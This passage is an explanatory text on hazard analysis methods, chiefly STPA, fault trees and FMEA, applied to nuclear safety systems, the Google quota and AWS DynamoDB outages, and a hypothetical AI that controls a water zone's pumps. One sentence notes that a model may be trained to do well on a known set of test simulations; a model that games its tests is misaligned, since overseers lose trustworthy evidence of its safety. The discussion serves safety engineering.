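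6. Find the minimal cut sets, and sort them by whether they contain only equipment failures, only commands or a mixture.

Williams and Clark tried this on a hypothetical feedwater system, which carries heat away from a reactor by pumping water to two steam generators. The top event was the loss of both generators. The ordinary tree had 36 cut sets, and the expanded one had 256. Of the 256, 36 contained only equipment failures and matched the original cut sets, a check that the new events had not changed the original tree's logic. Another 120 combined equipment failures with harmful commands, and the remaining 100 contained only harmful commands.

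Eight of the system's 18 digital components appeared in no cut set, so Williams and Clark suggest concentrating security spending on the other ten. This is reasonable for a loss of feedwater, but a component that cannot cause that hazard may cause another. *HAZCADS* (Clark and Williams, 2019) lists overcooling of the reactor as a separate hazard for a feedwater system, and that hazard would need its own fault tree.

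HAZCADS leaves out the fourth step of STPA. Each command enters the tree as an "undeveloped event", meaning that nobody has yet explained why a controller would give it. Clark and Williams warn that finding the explanations can take a lot of work, and EPRI leaves this to other procedures. The analyst doesn't assign probabilities to the commands, but can rank them by treating each one first as certain and then as impossible, and seeing how much the result changes. The ranking helps engineers decide how effective the safeguards for each component must be.

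### Duplicated systems that run the same software

A reactor shutdown system may have four copies of the same electronics, called divisions, so that one broken part cannot prevent a shutdown. But if all four divisions run the same program, they will all have the same software errors. Bao and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory, who also developed BAHAMAS, created a redundancy-guided version of STPA to find such errors.

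The analyst first draws the hardware and builds a fault tree of its failures, level by level, from whole divisions down to single modules. The control structure follows the same levels, so each unsafe control action clearly belongs in the tree beside the hardware failures of the same component. Next, the analyst looks for identical components that could all give the same unsafe command, and adds one event that makes them all do so together. Software then lists the minimal cut sets, and the analyst looks for the causes of the worst ones.

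Bao and colleagues applied this to a four-division shutdown system similar to those in modern plants. With a separate automatic backup and manual shutdown included, it took at least four events to stop the system from working. When the team considered only the main protection system, any one of 13 events was enough. Five were hardware faults shared by identical parts. A fault tree of hardware failures would have left out the other eight, which came from software in four kinds of component, each of which could either fail to send the shutdown signal or send it too late.

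The team assumed that components with the same function are identical, which is too pessimistic for a plant that buys them from different manufacturers. In one of the team's examples, a wrong steam-pressure signal makes every processor wait too long before ordering a shutdown. The original fault is in the information rather than a command, and the case closely resembles the frozen reading in the water zone. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) has since extended the method to trace unsafe information flows as well as unsafe control actions.

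Suppose the water utility buys a second server and runs a copy of the AI on it in case the first breaks down. Hardware failure now stops the AI only if both servers fail. But either copy would slow the pumps during a fire, so the fault tree needs a single event for this error in both copies, and the second server doesn't reduce its probability.

### Where the fire enters the tree

Listing "AI lowers the speed while a fire crew is drawing water" beside "pressure reading sticks high" in the water zone's fault tree could be misleading. Both events make the pump run too slowly, but grouping them would make the limiter, the operator and the standby pump all seem to protect the zone.

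During the fire, only the operator does. The limiter accepts the AI's order, and the pressure in the pump house never drops far enough to start the standby pump. The fire therefore needs its own branch, joined to the top event by an OR gate:

- Pressure falls below 1.5 bar in the top street during a fire (AND)
  - The crew opens one hydrant shortly before 22:00 and two more soon after
  - The AI lowers the speed while the crew is drawing water
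  - The operator does not raise the speed before the last two hydrants open

Suppose the analyst estimates from the fire service's records that there are 0.1 such fires a year, and the AI lowers the speed in 8 of 10 simulated ones. The operator has only four minutes, so the analyst assumes she fails half the time. The hazard then occurs 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04 times a year, or once in 25 years. This is 40 times the utility's target and 20 times the estimate for the stuck reading. If the analyst put the same fire in the wrong place in the tree, the estimate would be 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0000016 times a year, or once in 625,000 years.

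With only ten simulated fires, the true share could be as low as 0.44. Even that gives a frequency of 0.022 a year, 22 times the target, so the estimate is good enough to show that the utility must act. A standard value would have hidden this. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the nuclear industry commonly gives software failures a probability of one in 10,000, taken from the strictest level of IEC 61508. The laboratory considers this value overly cautious, but the simulated fires give a figure 8,000 times higher. Even if the standard value is cautious for shutdown software, it may be far too low for a learned controller in conditions it has rarely met.

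The 0.8 figure also leaves out most of what the STPA found. It does not reflect that the forecast outweighs the drop in pressure or that the top street has no sensor, which are the things an engineer could fix. It applies only to one version of the model, at one time of evening, with hydrants opened in one order.

The fault tree doesn't show that the limiter blocks the AI from recovering in small steps. By the time this happens, the pressure in the top street is already below 1.5 bar, so the top event has occurred. But two minutes of low pressure is very different from an hour for the fire crew, so the analyst could add a second top event, such as "pressure stays below 1.5 bar for more than ten minutes", which would include the limiter's rule. Labelling each command in the tree with its STPA number also helps, because a manager who sees 0.8 can then look up the explanation.

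### STPA in nuclear risk estimates and licensing

In the ESREL conference paper *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Koivisto (2025) tested whether STPA would improve an existing estimate of accident probability. The system studied was a backup at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland that keeps spent fuel under water if normal cooling fails. It has no automatic control, so workers open valves by hand and switch on the pump.

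The plant's risk model included 40 component failure modes from an FMEA and four operator errors. Koivisto reports that STPA could identify all 40 failure modes and produced scenarios similar to the four errors. In the car study, STPA missed eight of the hazards that FMEA found. The car team kept its two analysts apart, but Koivisto does not say whether he knew the existing list before he started, so his result is weaker evidence that STPA finds everything.

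STPA added most to the analysis of human error. The risk model uses a single probability to cover an operator not recognising the need for the backup or failing to operate it. Koivisto's scenarios include a worker who connects the pump to an empty tank because of wrong instructions, and one who cannot reach the valves because of flooding or radiation. Nuclear experts he spoke to found the control diagram the most useful part because it combined information from many documents in one picture.

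Koivisto still concluded that the benefits did not justify the extra time. The plant's analysts deliberately keep their model of human error simple so that it is easier to maintain, and any added detail would also need updating. His conclusion is convincing for a small, hand-operated system with a mature risk model. It applies much less to the water zone, where software makes most of the decisions. Koivisto expects STPA to become more useful as nuclear plants rely more on software.

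In the United States, the main question for regulators is whether one hidden defect could disable every copy of a digital safety system. The traditional protection is diversity, such as a backup that works on a different principle. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) tells its reviewers that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely such failures are, and that most digital systems are too complex to test fully. In 2023 the agency's commissioners approved, with changes, a staff proposal that would let applicants use risk estimates to justify their level of protection, even if they had no diverse automatic backup.

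STPA's role in these decisions is not yet settled. According to NRC's *Digital Instrumentation and Controls Research*, a web page updated in May 2026, the staff is still assessing how far evidence from STPA could replace traditional diversity. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, has asked the NRC to endorse the institute's guidance on common-cause failure in digital systems. An applicant can use an STPA to support its case but would be unwise to omit a diverse backup on that basis alone.

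The agency's staff practised STPA on a digital protection system in 2023, using documents from a withdrawn reactor design. Gutierrez, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learned in Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, report that the documents were long but did not explain how people would run the plant, so the team could not always tell why operators took certain actions. The team met weekly for five months and concluded that short, intensive sessions would have worked better. It had not yet settled what information a reviewer would need from an applicant. A water utility can avoid part of the problem with missing explanations by recording, for each of the operator's tasks, why she does it and what she is supposed to know at the time.

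### Reviewing a finished analysis

Rebstock (2022), in *Hazard Analysis*, a non-binding report for the NRC, points out that a reviewer can show that an entry is wrong but cannot prove that nothing is missing. He therefore considers the analysts very important. They need training in the method, detailed knowledge of the system, and enough independence from its designers to be objective. In the water zone, the supplier's engineers know the model best and should answer the reviewers' questions, but they should not approve the analysis.

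Rebstock found plenty of advice on carrying out a hazard analysis but very little on reviewing one. His main source for reviewers is the NRC's *Technical Basis to Review Hazard Analysis of Digital Safety Systems*, which has a checklist for recognising hazards.

Tracing is the easiest check to start with. The reviewer follows each requirement up to a loss. "The limiter must report each rejection within ten seconds" leads to the scenario in which nobody learns of a rejected order, then to low pressure, then to the loss of firefighting water. A requirement that leads to no loss may be left over from an old design. The reviewer then works down from each loss to look for missing requirements. If the water utility had stopped after the five requirements from the fire, the reviewer would find no requirement covering the night when a large customer stops drawing water and the pressure could burst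 a main.

Tracing cannot reveal a hazard that the analysts never wrote down. To find such hazards, a second team should redo part of the analysis, starting with its own interviews and drawing. The utility might choose the operator and the limiter for this, because mistakes there affect several branches of the tree. The overlap between the two teams' lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed.

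The utility can also test the second team by planting hazards. The organiser changes a copy of the documents, for example by setting the low-pressure alarm below 1.5 bar or deleting manual control from the shift-handover form, and keeps a list of the changes. Suppose the team finds 8 of 10 planted hazards and 24 real ones. If real hazards are equally easy to find, there are about 24 ÷ 0.8 = 30 of them, and the team has missed about six. But with only ten planted hazards, the total could be from about 25 to 54. It is probably towards the upper end, because the organiser can plant only hazards that somebody has already thought of.

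Finally, the reviewer needs a record of what the analysts left out and why. Bao and colleagues set a good example by stating that they assumed a reactor at full power, with no maintenance under way and no equipment bypassed. They also assumed that one type of processor sends a single signal that the wiring then splits, which reduced the possible unsafe control actions for that processor from 512 to 128. An engineer who knows that a plant is wired differently can see at once which part of the analysis to redo.

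For the water zone, one entry might exclude the case where a crew opens more than three hydrants, because the fire service has agreed to that limit. The record should include the name of the person who accepted the exclusion and what would invalidate it, in this case a change to the agreement.

### What reopens the analysis

Every hazard analysis rests on assumptions that can stop being true even if no one at the utility decides to change the system. For each important assumption, the analyst should therefore choose a signal that would show when it has failed. The table lists these signals for the water zone.

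| What changes | Assumption that may fail | Signal to watch | What to redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier retrains the model | The new version handles rare conditions at least as well as the old one | Worse results on a fixed set of simulated fires, heatwaves and frozen readings | The AI's unsafe control actions, and every probability measured on the old version |
| The AI gets a new tool or permission | It can change only the speed of the main pumps | Any login, file change or command from the AI's account that is not on the approved list | The control structure, then the new commands |
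| Customers use water differently | The tests and training data resemble present demand | Water use outside the forecast's 90 per cent range on far more than one evening in ten | The simulations, and the estimates based on past operation |
| A near miss occurs | The safeguards fail as rarely as the tree assumes | The standby pump starts, or the limiter rejects several orders in a row | The branch that the event followed |
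| Managers give the operator more zones | She can respond in time | A longer delay between an alarm and her first action | The task network and her probability of failure |

The signals should not all depend on the same equipment. If the telemetry server freezes, the limiter will reject nothing, so the only sign of the near miss would be the standby pump starting. The utility should add the missing signal for that pump and send it to the control room by a route that bypasses the server.

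Setting thresholds in advance also helps, because people can explain away almost any single odd result. If a 90 per cent range is accurate, water use should fall outside it on about three evenings in 30. If the evenings were independent, eight or more would fall outside it by chance in less than 1 per cent of 30-evening periods. Hot weather lasts for days, so the evenings are not quite independent, and a heatwave could cross the threshold without any lasting change in demand. The utility would want to check the AI during a heatwave anyway.

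The team can judge near misses in the same way. The corrected event tree predicts that a stuck reading will start the standby pump about once in ten years, so one start is no reason to reject the tree. At that rate, the probability of two starts in the same year is only about 1 in 200. If that happened, the team should look for a cause of stuck readings that it had missed, or a reason the operator catches fewer of them than expected.

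Repeating a whole STPA every three months would be impractical, and retraining the model doesn't require it. The supplier can run the fixed simulations on each new version while the old one stays in service, and the analyst then reopens only the entries that depend on a changed result. This works only if the links between entries are up to date. Koivisto found these links difficult to track in an ordinary spreadsheet once the control structure changed, even for a simple system. A utility without special software could at least number each entry and record beside it the assumptions it depends on and the model version the analysts tested.

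The supplier will also learn which simulations are in the set, and may train the model to do well on them. The utility should withhold some simulations from the supplier and add new ones after every near miss.

### Language models as analysts

Much of this upkeep is repetitive, so researchers are trying to automate it. In 2024 Idaho National Laboratory introduced a language-processing tool to speed up parts of its reliability methods, and investigated how generative AI could help.

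A language model's speed is easier to demonstrate than its accuracy. GPT-4o worked quickly and cheaply on the trail app, but that does not show how many of the hazards it listed were correct or which hazards it missed.

A utility could measure this on a part of its system that its own analysts have already covered. Suppose two analysts spent ten hours on the AI's commands and found 50 unsafe control actions, and a language model given the same drawings lists 60. The analysts accept 40 of the model's entries and reject 20. Of the rejected entries, 14 are repeats or harmless and 6 are made up, such as a command based on a flow meter that the zone does not have. Of the accepted entries, 34 were already on the analysts' list and 6 are new.

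Two thirds of the model's entries are therefore correct, but the model missed 16 of the 50 that the analysts had found. If checking takes five minutes an entry, the 60 entries take five hours. Using the model instead of the analysts' own search would save five hours but lose 16 unsafe control actions, and the one about the fire might be among them. Using it as a second reader would add five hours of work and find six new entries. The utility could not get both the time saving and the new entries at once, although a vendor could truthfully advertise both.

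The analysts should write their own list before they see the model's. People who have read a long and plausible list may well stop looking, much as the radiologists followed wrong suggestions about mammograms. The utility should also record the model's version and instructions with the results, because a later version may produce a different list from the same drawings.

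## Checking hazard lists against real incidents

A utility needs a hazard list that includes the accidents it would otherwise have had. An extra reader, human or machine, can make the list longer, but the utility can only tell whether it includes those accidents by comparing it with real incidents. Predictive validity is the match between the hazards that analysts list beforehand and what later happens.

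### Scoring a list

Suppose two teams analyse the same hypothetical water network. One lists 40 loss scenarios and the other lists 400, and both teams put their lists away. Over the next ten years, the network has ten incidents. The shorter list covers six of them, and the longer list covers the same six and three more.

| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios listed | 40 | 400 |
| Incidents covered, out of 10 | 6 | 9 |
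| Recall (share of incidents that the list covers) | 60% | 90% |
| Precision (share of listed scenarios that happened) | 15% | about 2% |
| Hours to investigate the list, at two hours a scenario | 80 | 800 |

The long list has better recall and worse precision. Its 360 extra scenarios took 720 more hours and covered three more incidents, or 240 hours per additional incident. A utility would gladly spend 240 hours to keep sewage out of the drinking water, but not to avoid a short dip in pressure that no customer noticed.

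Ten incidents are also too few to rank the teams. A list that covers six of the ten could have a true recall anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent. The two lists differ on only three incidents. If the teams were equally good, each of those three would be equally likely to favour either team, and all three would favour the same team one time in four.

The score also depends on what counts as a match. An entry such as "AI sets a wrong pump speed" would match the frozen telemetry server, the fire in the top street and almost anything else the AI could do, but it is too vague for an engineer to design a safeguard from it. A fairer rule counts an entry as a match only if it describes the command and the circumstances closely enough to suggest a measure that would have prevented the incident. The teams should agree on the rule before the first incident, and somebody who doesn't know which team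 wrote which entry should apply it.

### Why a good list can score badly

A listed hazard may never occur because it was listed by mistake or because the water utility prevented it. After the STPA of the fire, the utility could put a sensor in the top street and stop the AI from slowing the pumps while a crew is drawing water. If ten years then pass without low pressure during a fire, that scenario counts as a false alarm in the precision score.

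Fixing listed hazards also distorts recall, because those hazards no longer cause incidents. Suppose a network has 20 hazards, each of which would cause one incident in the next ten years if left unfixed. The analysts list 15 of them, and the utility fixes 12 of those. The remaining three listed hazards and the five unlisted ones cause eight incidents. Recall is three out of eight, or 38 per cent, although the analysts found 75 per cent of the hazards. If the utility had fixed all 15, recall would be zero.

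A hazard can also be real and do no harm because something else catches it. At a meeting recorded in the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013), Ray Torok, a project manager at EPRI, argued that faulty software can be perfectly safe for a plant if the design manages the faults at a higher level. The chairman, Charles Brown, replied that he had never seen anyone deliver error-free code, however long the testing, and yet the systems worked. In the water zone, the AI might several times a year order a speed that would burst a main, but no pipe is damaged because the limiter rejects the order.

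Counting matches with real incidents therefore reveals little about a hazard list that people have acted on. Researchers have looked for other methods, and the easiest is to compare the list with one that experts consider correct.

### Agreement with experts

Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors*, had three groups of participants apply STPA, EAST Broken Links and Net-HARMS on two occasions. The researchers measured reliability by checking whether the same people identified the same risks both times, not whether different analysts agreed. They measured validity by comparing the participants' risks with expert judgement rather than a record of later incidents, so the study tests agreement with experts, not prediction of incidents.

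The team scored participants' lists using signal detection theory, which engineers first applied to problems such as telling a radar echo from noise. A risk counts as a hit if both the participant and the experts list it, a miss if only the experts do, and a false alarm if only the participant does. Suppose the experts list 50 risks and a participant lists 40, of which 25 match. The participant has 25 hits, 25 misses and 15 false alarms. Some of the 15 may be real hazards that the experts overlooked, but this scoring would still count them as errors.

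STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity. The differences between the methods were not statistically significant. The methods may be about equally good, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference. Hulme and colleagues still see merit in using all three if researchers extend them to improve their reliability and validity.

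The reliability result is a reason for caution about any single analysis. If people list different risks on a second attempt, chance partly determines which risks the first list includes and which it misses. An analyst who finds each hazard with probability 0.6 would find, on average, 1 − (0.4 × 0.4) = 84 per cent of them in two independent attempts. A real second attempt would add less, because people tend to think of the same things again. But it takes little effort to repeat the analysis of the most important commands after a few weeks, without looking at the first list.

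John Thomas, the MIT engineer who co-wrote the STPA handbook, proposes a more mechanical remedy in *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*. Software lists every combination of the conditions that matter to a command, so the analyst only has to judge each one. His example is a valve that isolates one of a nuclear plant's steam generators. The conditions are whether a generator tube, the feedwater pipe or the steam line has ruptured, and whether the plant's other support systems are adequate. These four yes-or-no conditions give 16 combinations. In the seven where something has ruptured and the other systems are inadequate, closing the valve and leaving it open are both hazardous. An analyst working from memory could easily have listed only one of those two hazards.

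Two analysts who start from the same conditions get the same rows, so the table should improve reliability. It improves validity less, because it leaves out any condition the analysts didn't choose. For example, a table for the water zone with no column for street height would not show why the top street loses pressure first. Each new yes-or-no condition also doubles the number of rows, so ten conditions give 1,024 rows.

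### Tests that hide the accident

A stronger test gives analysts the design of a system that has already had an accident, but doesn't tell them about the accident. EPRI ran such a test on high-pressure coolant injection, which pumps water into a reactor that is losing coolant. In his slides, Thomas calls it a "blind study to test multiple methods" and says the aim was to find which methods could identify the accident. Torok told the NRC's advisers that engineers at member utilities found the traditional methods less effective than they wanted for digital controls, which gave EPRI a practical reason to run the test.

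This design removes most of the benefit of hindsight. However, Thomas's slides do not name the methods or the teams, or report which of them found the accident, so they can't show that any method did better than the others.

Even a clear result would be limited evidence, because the test used one accident. Suppose six teams each used a different method, and each had a one-in-six chance of finding the accident. The chance that exactly one team would find it is about 40 per cent, and that team's method would look better than the others through luck. To rank the methods, EPRI would need several teams per method, several accidents, and a count of the scenarios each team listed, because a team that lists 1,000 scenarios should find more accidents than one that lists 50.

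*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a similar approach, tried on several real systems in a project sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Specialists from the FAA, its European and Brazilian counterparts, the UN's civil aviation agency and NASA learned STPA in workshops and applied it to systems that had already been through the standard safety assessment. The organisers waited until afterwards to reveal the problems that had been found in operation, which neither the participants nor the original teams had known about.

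Thomas and Van Houdt report that the participants found real flaws that independent teams using existing methods had overlooked. Their summary does not give the number of flaws, the share of the operational problems that STPA found or the length of the lists. The result is good evidence that STPA can find something the standard process missed, but a utility can't use it to estimate how often this will happen.

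The NRC had earlier run a trial with about 60 of its own staff, through six seminars, four workshops and a discussion forum. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) reports much the same result: the staff found real flaws in digital control designs that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. It also concludes that a small team with complementary backgrounds can achieve consistent results. That conclusion is more optimistic than the measurements by Hulme and colleagues, but it describes teams working with an expert facilitator and is based mostly on observation and participant feedback.

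The NRC staff were more cautious in their own part of the report. They did not yet understand what determines the quality of an STPA, or how much the result depends on the analysts' competence. They wanted experience on a real project before they had to judge an application that relied on STPA in place of a diverse backup.

### The advantage of going second

Both regulators' results favour STPA partly because of a selection effect. Engineers fix most of the hazards that the original analysis identifies, so the problems that come up in operation are mostly ones it missed. The original method therefore scores close to zero on those problems, and any other method that finds a few of them looks better.

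Suppose a system has 100 hazards. The standard methods would find 90 and STPA would find 80, with 75 found by both. If engineers use the standard methods first and fix the 90 hazards they find, all later incidents come from the other ten, of which STPA would have found five. A comparison based on those incidents gives STPA 50 per cent and the standard methods zero, although the standard methods found more hazards overall. If the engineers use STPA first instead, later incidents come from the 20 hazards it misses. The standard methods would have found 15 of those, so the same comparison gives them 75 per cent and STPA zero.

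The regulators' findings are still useful to a utility that already has fault trees and an FMEA and wants to know whether a second method would add anything, because the tests covered that situation. The findings support adding STPA to the older analysis, but not replacing the older analysis with it.

Much of the favourable evidence for STPA comes through Thomas, who has a stake in the method. He led the NRC investigation, was the first author of the aviation report and attended the 2013 meeting as part of EPRI's team. His involvement is natural because few people know STPA as well, and NRC and FAA staff also took part in the work. By contrast, Hulme and colleagues compared STPA with two rival methods and found no clear winner.

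The aviation project also covered the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In both crashes, an automatic function repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from one sensor, much as the frozen server makes the water-zone AI keep slowing the pumps. Most participants believed STPA would catch the aircraft's automation and human-factors problems more reliably than current practice.

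This was an opinion about a famous accident, and the participants already knew which sensor and function to suspect. Thomas and Van Houdt also mention regulators and industry groups that used STPA to identify the aircraft's weaknesses, in some cases before they received the findings of the accident investigations. That is better evidence than the opinions, but anyone who starts work after a crash knows that something is wrong with the aircraft and has a good idea of where to look.

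The participants pointed out that when a new method reveals a new weakness, a manufacturer has little incentive to tell a regulator who has not adopted the method, because doing so could delay certification. Outsiders may therefore be least likely to hear about the best evidence for a method, which is the hazards a company finds and fixes before an accident.

### Google's quota outage

Google has published more than most companies about hazards found before they cause incidents, but its main worked example is an outage. Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss, who work on reliability at Google, describe the outage in a USENIX article.

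Google limits how much computing capacity each of its internal services may use. A program called the rightsizer compares each limit, or quota, with actual use, and lowers the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. In 2021 the rightsizer received a wrong figure for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that somebody could step in if it was wrong, but it sent no notice that a reduction was pending. When the delay ended, the new quota took effect and caused a significant outage.

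Falzone and Treynor Sloss show how STPA leads to this scenario. The rightsizer's command to reduce a quota is unsafe if it leaves a service with less than it needs. One of STPA's standard questions is whether the controller could receive wrong feedback. The usage figure came from several data collectors and some complicated arithmetic, so it could plausibly be too low, and the rightsizer could then issue an unsafe command while working as designed. Engineers had paid a lot of attention to the rule for adjusting quotas but much less to the usage figure it relied on.

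The article presents the analysis before the outage, so a reader could take it for a prediction. Falzone and Treynor Sloss don't say which happened first. If the outage did, the example teaches the method well but doesn't test it, because an engineer who remembers a false usage figure will naturally ask about usage figures.

Other methods could have listed the same cause. An FMEA of the usage calculation could have included "gives too low a value", and an analyst who followed the effect through to the rightsizer would have reached the outage. An event tree would probably have understated the risk by counting the waiting period as a safeguard, with perhaps a 0.9 probability that somebody corrects a wrong quota in time. The true probability was close to zero because nobody received a message about the pending change. A task network would have revealed the missing notification if the analyst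 had asked who needed to know about a pending reduction and how they would find out.

The article makes a stronger claim about other systems. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that STPA has revealed hundreds of scenarios at Google, with a wide range of impacts, and that each analysis took a few engineer-weeks. Google fixed these scenarios before they led to an outage, some with quick patches and others with longer redesigns. Holthaus gives the same record as the reason for expanding the training, which began with a class of 40.

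These hazards were found beforehand, so hindsight is not the problem, but because Google fixed them all, there is no way to tell how many of the hundreds would have caused an outage. If 30 out of 300 scenarios would have happened within five years, the work was almost certainly worthwhile, but if only one would have, the engineers might have done better to spend their time on something else.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) repeats a more specific claim, that STPA would have prevented at least four major incidents. The claim concerns a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. It comes from *STPA at Google*, a 2021 document by Falzone and Thomas. Thomas also led the regulators' trials. The document is not listed on Google's public web page of its talks and articles on the method.

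"Would have prevented" could mean either that the engineers listed four scenarios that later happened because nobody had fixed them yet, or that they analysed systems that had already had four incidents and found the causes, perhaps knowing what to look for. Only the first would be a successful prediction. To tell which happened, a reader would need the date of each scenario and incident, what the engineers knew at the time, and how many other scenarios they had listed. Until Google publishes those details, it is better to treat the four incidents as a reason to try the method than as a measure of how well it works.

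A company with many similar systems could settle the question without leaving known hazards unfixed. Suppose it plans to analyse 40 systems over two years and picks 20 at random to go first. After the first year, it compares outages in the 20 analysed systems with outages in the 20 still waiting. Counting outages, rather than matches with a hazard list, avoids the problem of prevented hazards. However, the comparison would need many outages. If the waiting systems had 12 and the analysed ones 5, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance about one time in seven.

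### The AWS outage, method by method

In October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing capacity to other companies, disrupted much of the internet. The system at fault was conventional automation, not a learned model, but it ran a service that many others depend on. Entropic Thoughts' *AWS DynamoDB Outage Analysis*, a blog post by an outsider, quotes the company's account of the cause and applies STPA to it.

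DynamoDB is an AWS database service. To reach it, a customer's computer looks up its address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan, which sets out how to share traffic among the machines that receive customers' requests. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, work independently to put the latest plan into effect. If one copy breaks, the others carry on. The outage developed in six steps:

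1. One Enactor met unusually long delays while it was applying a plan.
2. The Planner went on producing newer plans.
3. A second Enactor applied one of the newer plans everywhere, and quickly.
4. The delayed Enactor then put its old plan in place of the newer one at the service's main address in one region. It had checked that its plan was the newer of the two, but only at the start, and this was no longer true.
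5. The second Enactor ran its routine clean-up and deleted the old plan, because it was many generations out of date.
6. This left the address record empty. With no active plan, none of the Enactors could apply another.

The blogger uses STPA to examine four commands and finds 13 unsafe control actions. One is an Enactor deleting a plan while it is active, which is step five. Another is no plan going into effect when none is active, which is the last step. The blogger concludes that the analysis uncovered every contributing cause, could have taken about two hours, and would have prevented the outage if AWS had done it beforehand.

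The blogger acknowledges using the outage timeline to work out how the system was built, but hindsight also narrowed the analysis. To save time, the blogger analysed only the parts that contributed to the outage, and argues that this should not affect the result. However, a team that did not know where the fault was would have had to analyse many other parts of AWS, which would have taken longer than the two hours reported.

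The most important finding also came from the outage itself. In the blogger's control structure, the Enactors can find out which plan is active, but the blogger later concludes that they do not check this before deleting a plan, citing the description of the outage. The STPA question would have given an AWS engineer a good reason to read the code, and the engineer could then have found that the check was missing. The blog post shows that someone could have asked the question before the outage, but not that they would have answered it correctly.

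The same hindsight affects any judgement of what the other methods would have needed, including the judgements in the table. For each method, it gives an entry that would have covered the outage.

| Method | Entry that would have covered the outage | What the analyst would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | The clean-up deletes the plan in use | A reason to list a program that does its normal job at the wrong moment |
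| Fault tree | An old plan becomes active, and the clean-up then deletes it | "Address record is empty" as the top event, and attention to the order of events |
| Event tree | One Enactor falls far behind the others | The knowledge that a long delay defeats the check on a plan's age |
| STPA | An Enactor deletes a plan while it is active | At least two Enactors in the drawing, and deletion listed as a command |
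| FRAM | One Enactor runs slowly while another runs fast | Realistic figures for how long a delay can last |
| Task network | Engineers do not learn that the Enactors are stuck | An account of how staff notice the problem and take over |

The outage arose from two working Enactors, one running slowly and one quickly, that interfered with each other. A fault tree could easily have understated this risk. An analyst would probably have put the three Enactors under an AND gate, reasoning that addresses stop being updated only if all three fail. If each fails independently with probability 0.01, the gate gives a probability of one in a million. That calculation leaves out interference between working Enactors, and every extra Enactor adds more pairs that can interfere in this way.

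STPA leads most clearly to the cause, because deleting a plan is a command and the analyst has to consider when it would be unsafe. But the result depends on how the analyst draws the control structure. An analyst could naturally draw the three identical Enactors as one box to keep the diagram simple, and would then find it much harder to think of "another controller has changed the active plan". FRAM may have suited the case equally well, since nothing broke and the harm came from two ordinary variations in speed.

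The most useful part of the blog post for testing STPA may be its list of six further problems, which the outage did not confirm but which could contribute to a future one. For example, an Enactor might reject a good plan because the bad one now in use is newer, or the system might be unable to start from empty. The list is public and dated, so if AWS later reports an outage from one of these causes, that will count as a successful prediction using STPA, even though an outsider made it from a short description. If no such outage occurs, AWS engineers may have already fixed the problems, or the problems may have existed only in the blogger's diagram.

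### Testing a list at one utility

The evidence from EPRI, the regulators, Google and AWS covers nuclear plants, aircraft and conventional software. For AI-managed infrastructure, the most useful evidence would be a dated hazard analysis of a service that later had an incident, and a record of what its operator fixed between the analysis and the incident. A utility can start collecting this evidence itself.

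The team should keep the hazard list as it stood on a fixed date and record the AI model's version with it. Later additions go on a separate list, because the team could otherwise mistake them for hazards it had identified by that date. When an incident occurs, someone outside the team uses the rule agreed at the start to decide whether the dated list covers it.

One water zone has too few accidents to score a hazard list, so the utility should count near misses as well. Suppose that in three years the standby pump starts 3 times and the limiter rejects a run of orders 9 times. If the dated list covers 9 of those 12 events, its measured recall is 75 per cent, and its true recall is probably between 43 and 95 per cent. The range is wide, but a list with a true recall of 20 per cent would be very unlikely to cover 9 of the 12.

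Safeguards that log their own actions also solve part of the problem of prevented hazards. Suppose the utility adds the rule that stops the AI from slowing the pumps while the flow is well above the forecast. If the rule only blocks the order, ten years without an incident will not show whether the fire scenario was real. If it also records each order it blocks, the first blocked order during a fire will confirm the scenario without anyone losing water. If the log stays empty even though the fire service has opened hydrants on evenings when the forecast was falling, that would suggest that the current version of the model does not make this mistake, and the utility could turn its attention elsewhere until the next retraining.

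Utilities could also run EPRI's kind of test on each other. One utility would give another its drawings and procedures from before an incident, without mentioning the incident, and the second utility's analysts would list the hazards. If five utilities each contributed two incidents, the ten incidents would be enough to show that a method misses nearly everything, but not to rank two good methods. The utilities should also include some systems that have had no incident. Otherwise the analysts will know that every drawing contains a fault and will search harder than they would in their normal work.

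## Checking predicted probabilities against what happened

A utility can learn something about its hazard list from a dozen near misses, but it needs far more experience to check a small probability. Suppose an analyst predicts one accident in 10,000 years at a plant. If the prediction is right, the plant has a 99.6 per cent chance of running for 40 years without an accident. If accidents are ten times more frequent, the chance is still 96 per cent, so 40 years without an accident is almost no evidence for either figure. The plant would have to run for about 30,000 years without an accident to support the prediction, by the zero-failure bound.

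### What can be tested

An analyst can test the parts of the calculation instead. The water zone's event tree uses a 0.02 probability that the standby pump fails to start. If that figure is right, the pump should fail about five times in five years of weekly tests. The chance of twelve or more failures would be less than 1 per cent, so that many would be good evidence that 0.02 is too low.

The figure for every part can pass such a test while the total is badly wrong. The first event tree for the stuck reading had this problem because it left out the shared server. Near misses are a better check on how the analyst combined the figures, because they test several safeguards at once.

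Pooling records from similar plants also helps. In 25 years, 400 plants accumulate 10,000 plant-years. They should have about one accident if the prediction is right and about ten if it is ten times too low. Four or more accidents would have a 2 per cent probability in the first case, and three or fewer would have a 1 per cent probability in the second, so the number of accidents would probably be enough to distinguish between the two cases. This assumes that the plants are alike, that their accidents are independent, and that the plants change little over the 25 years.

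### Fourteen crews in a simulator

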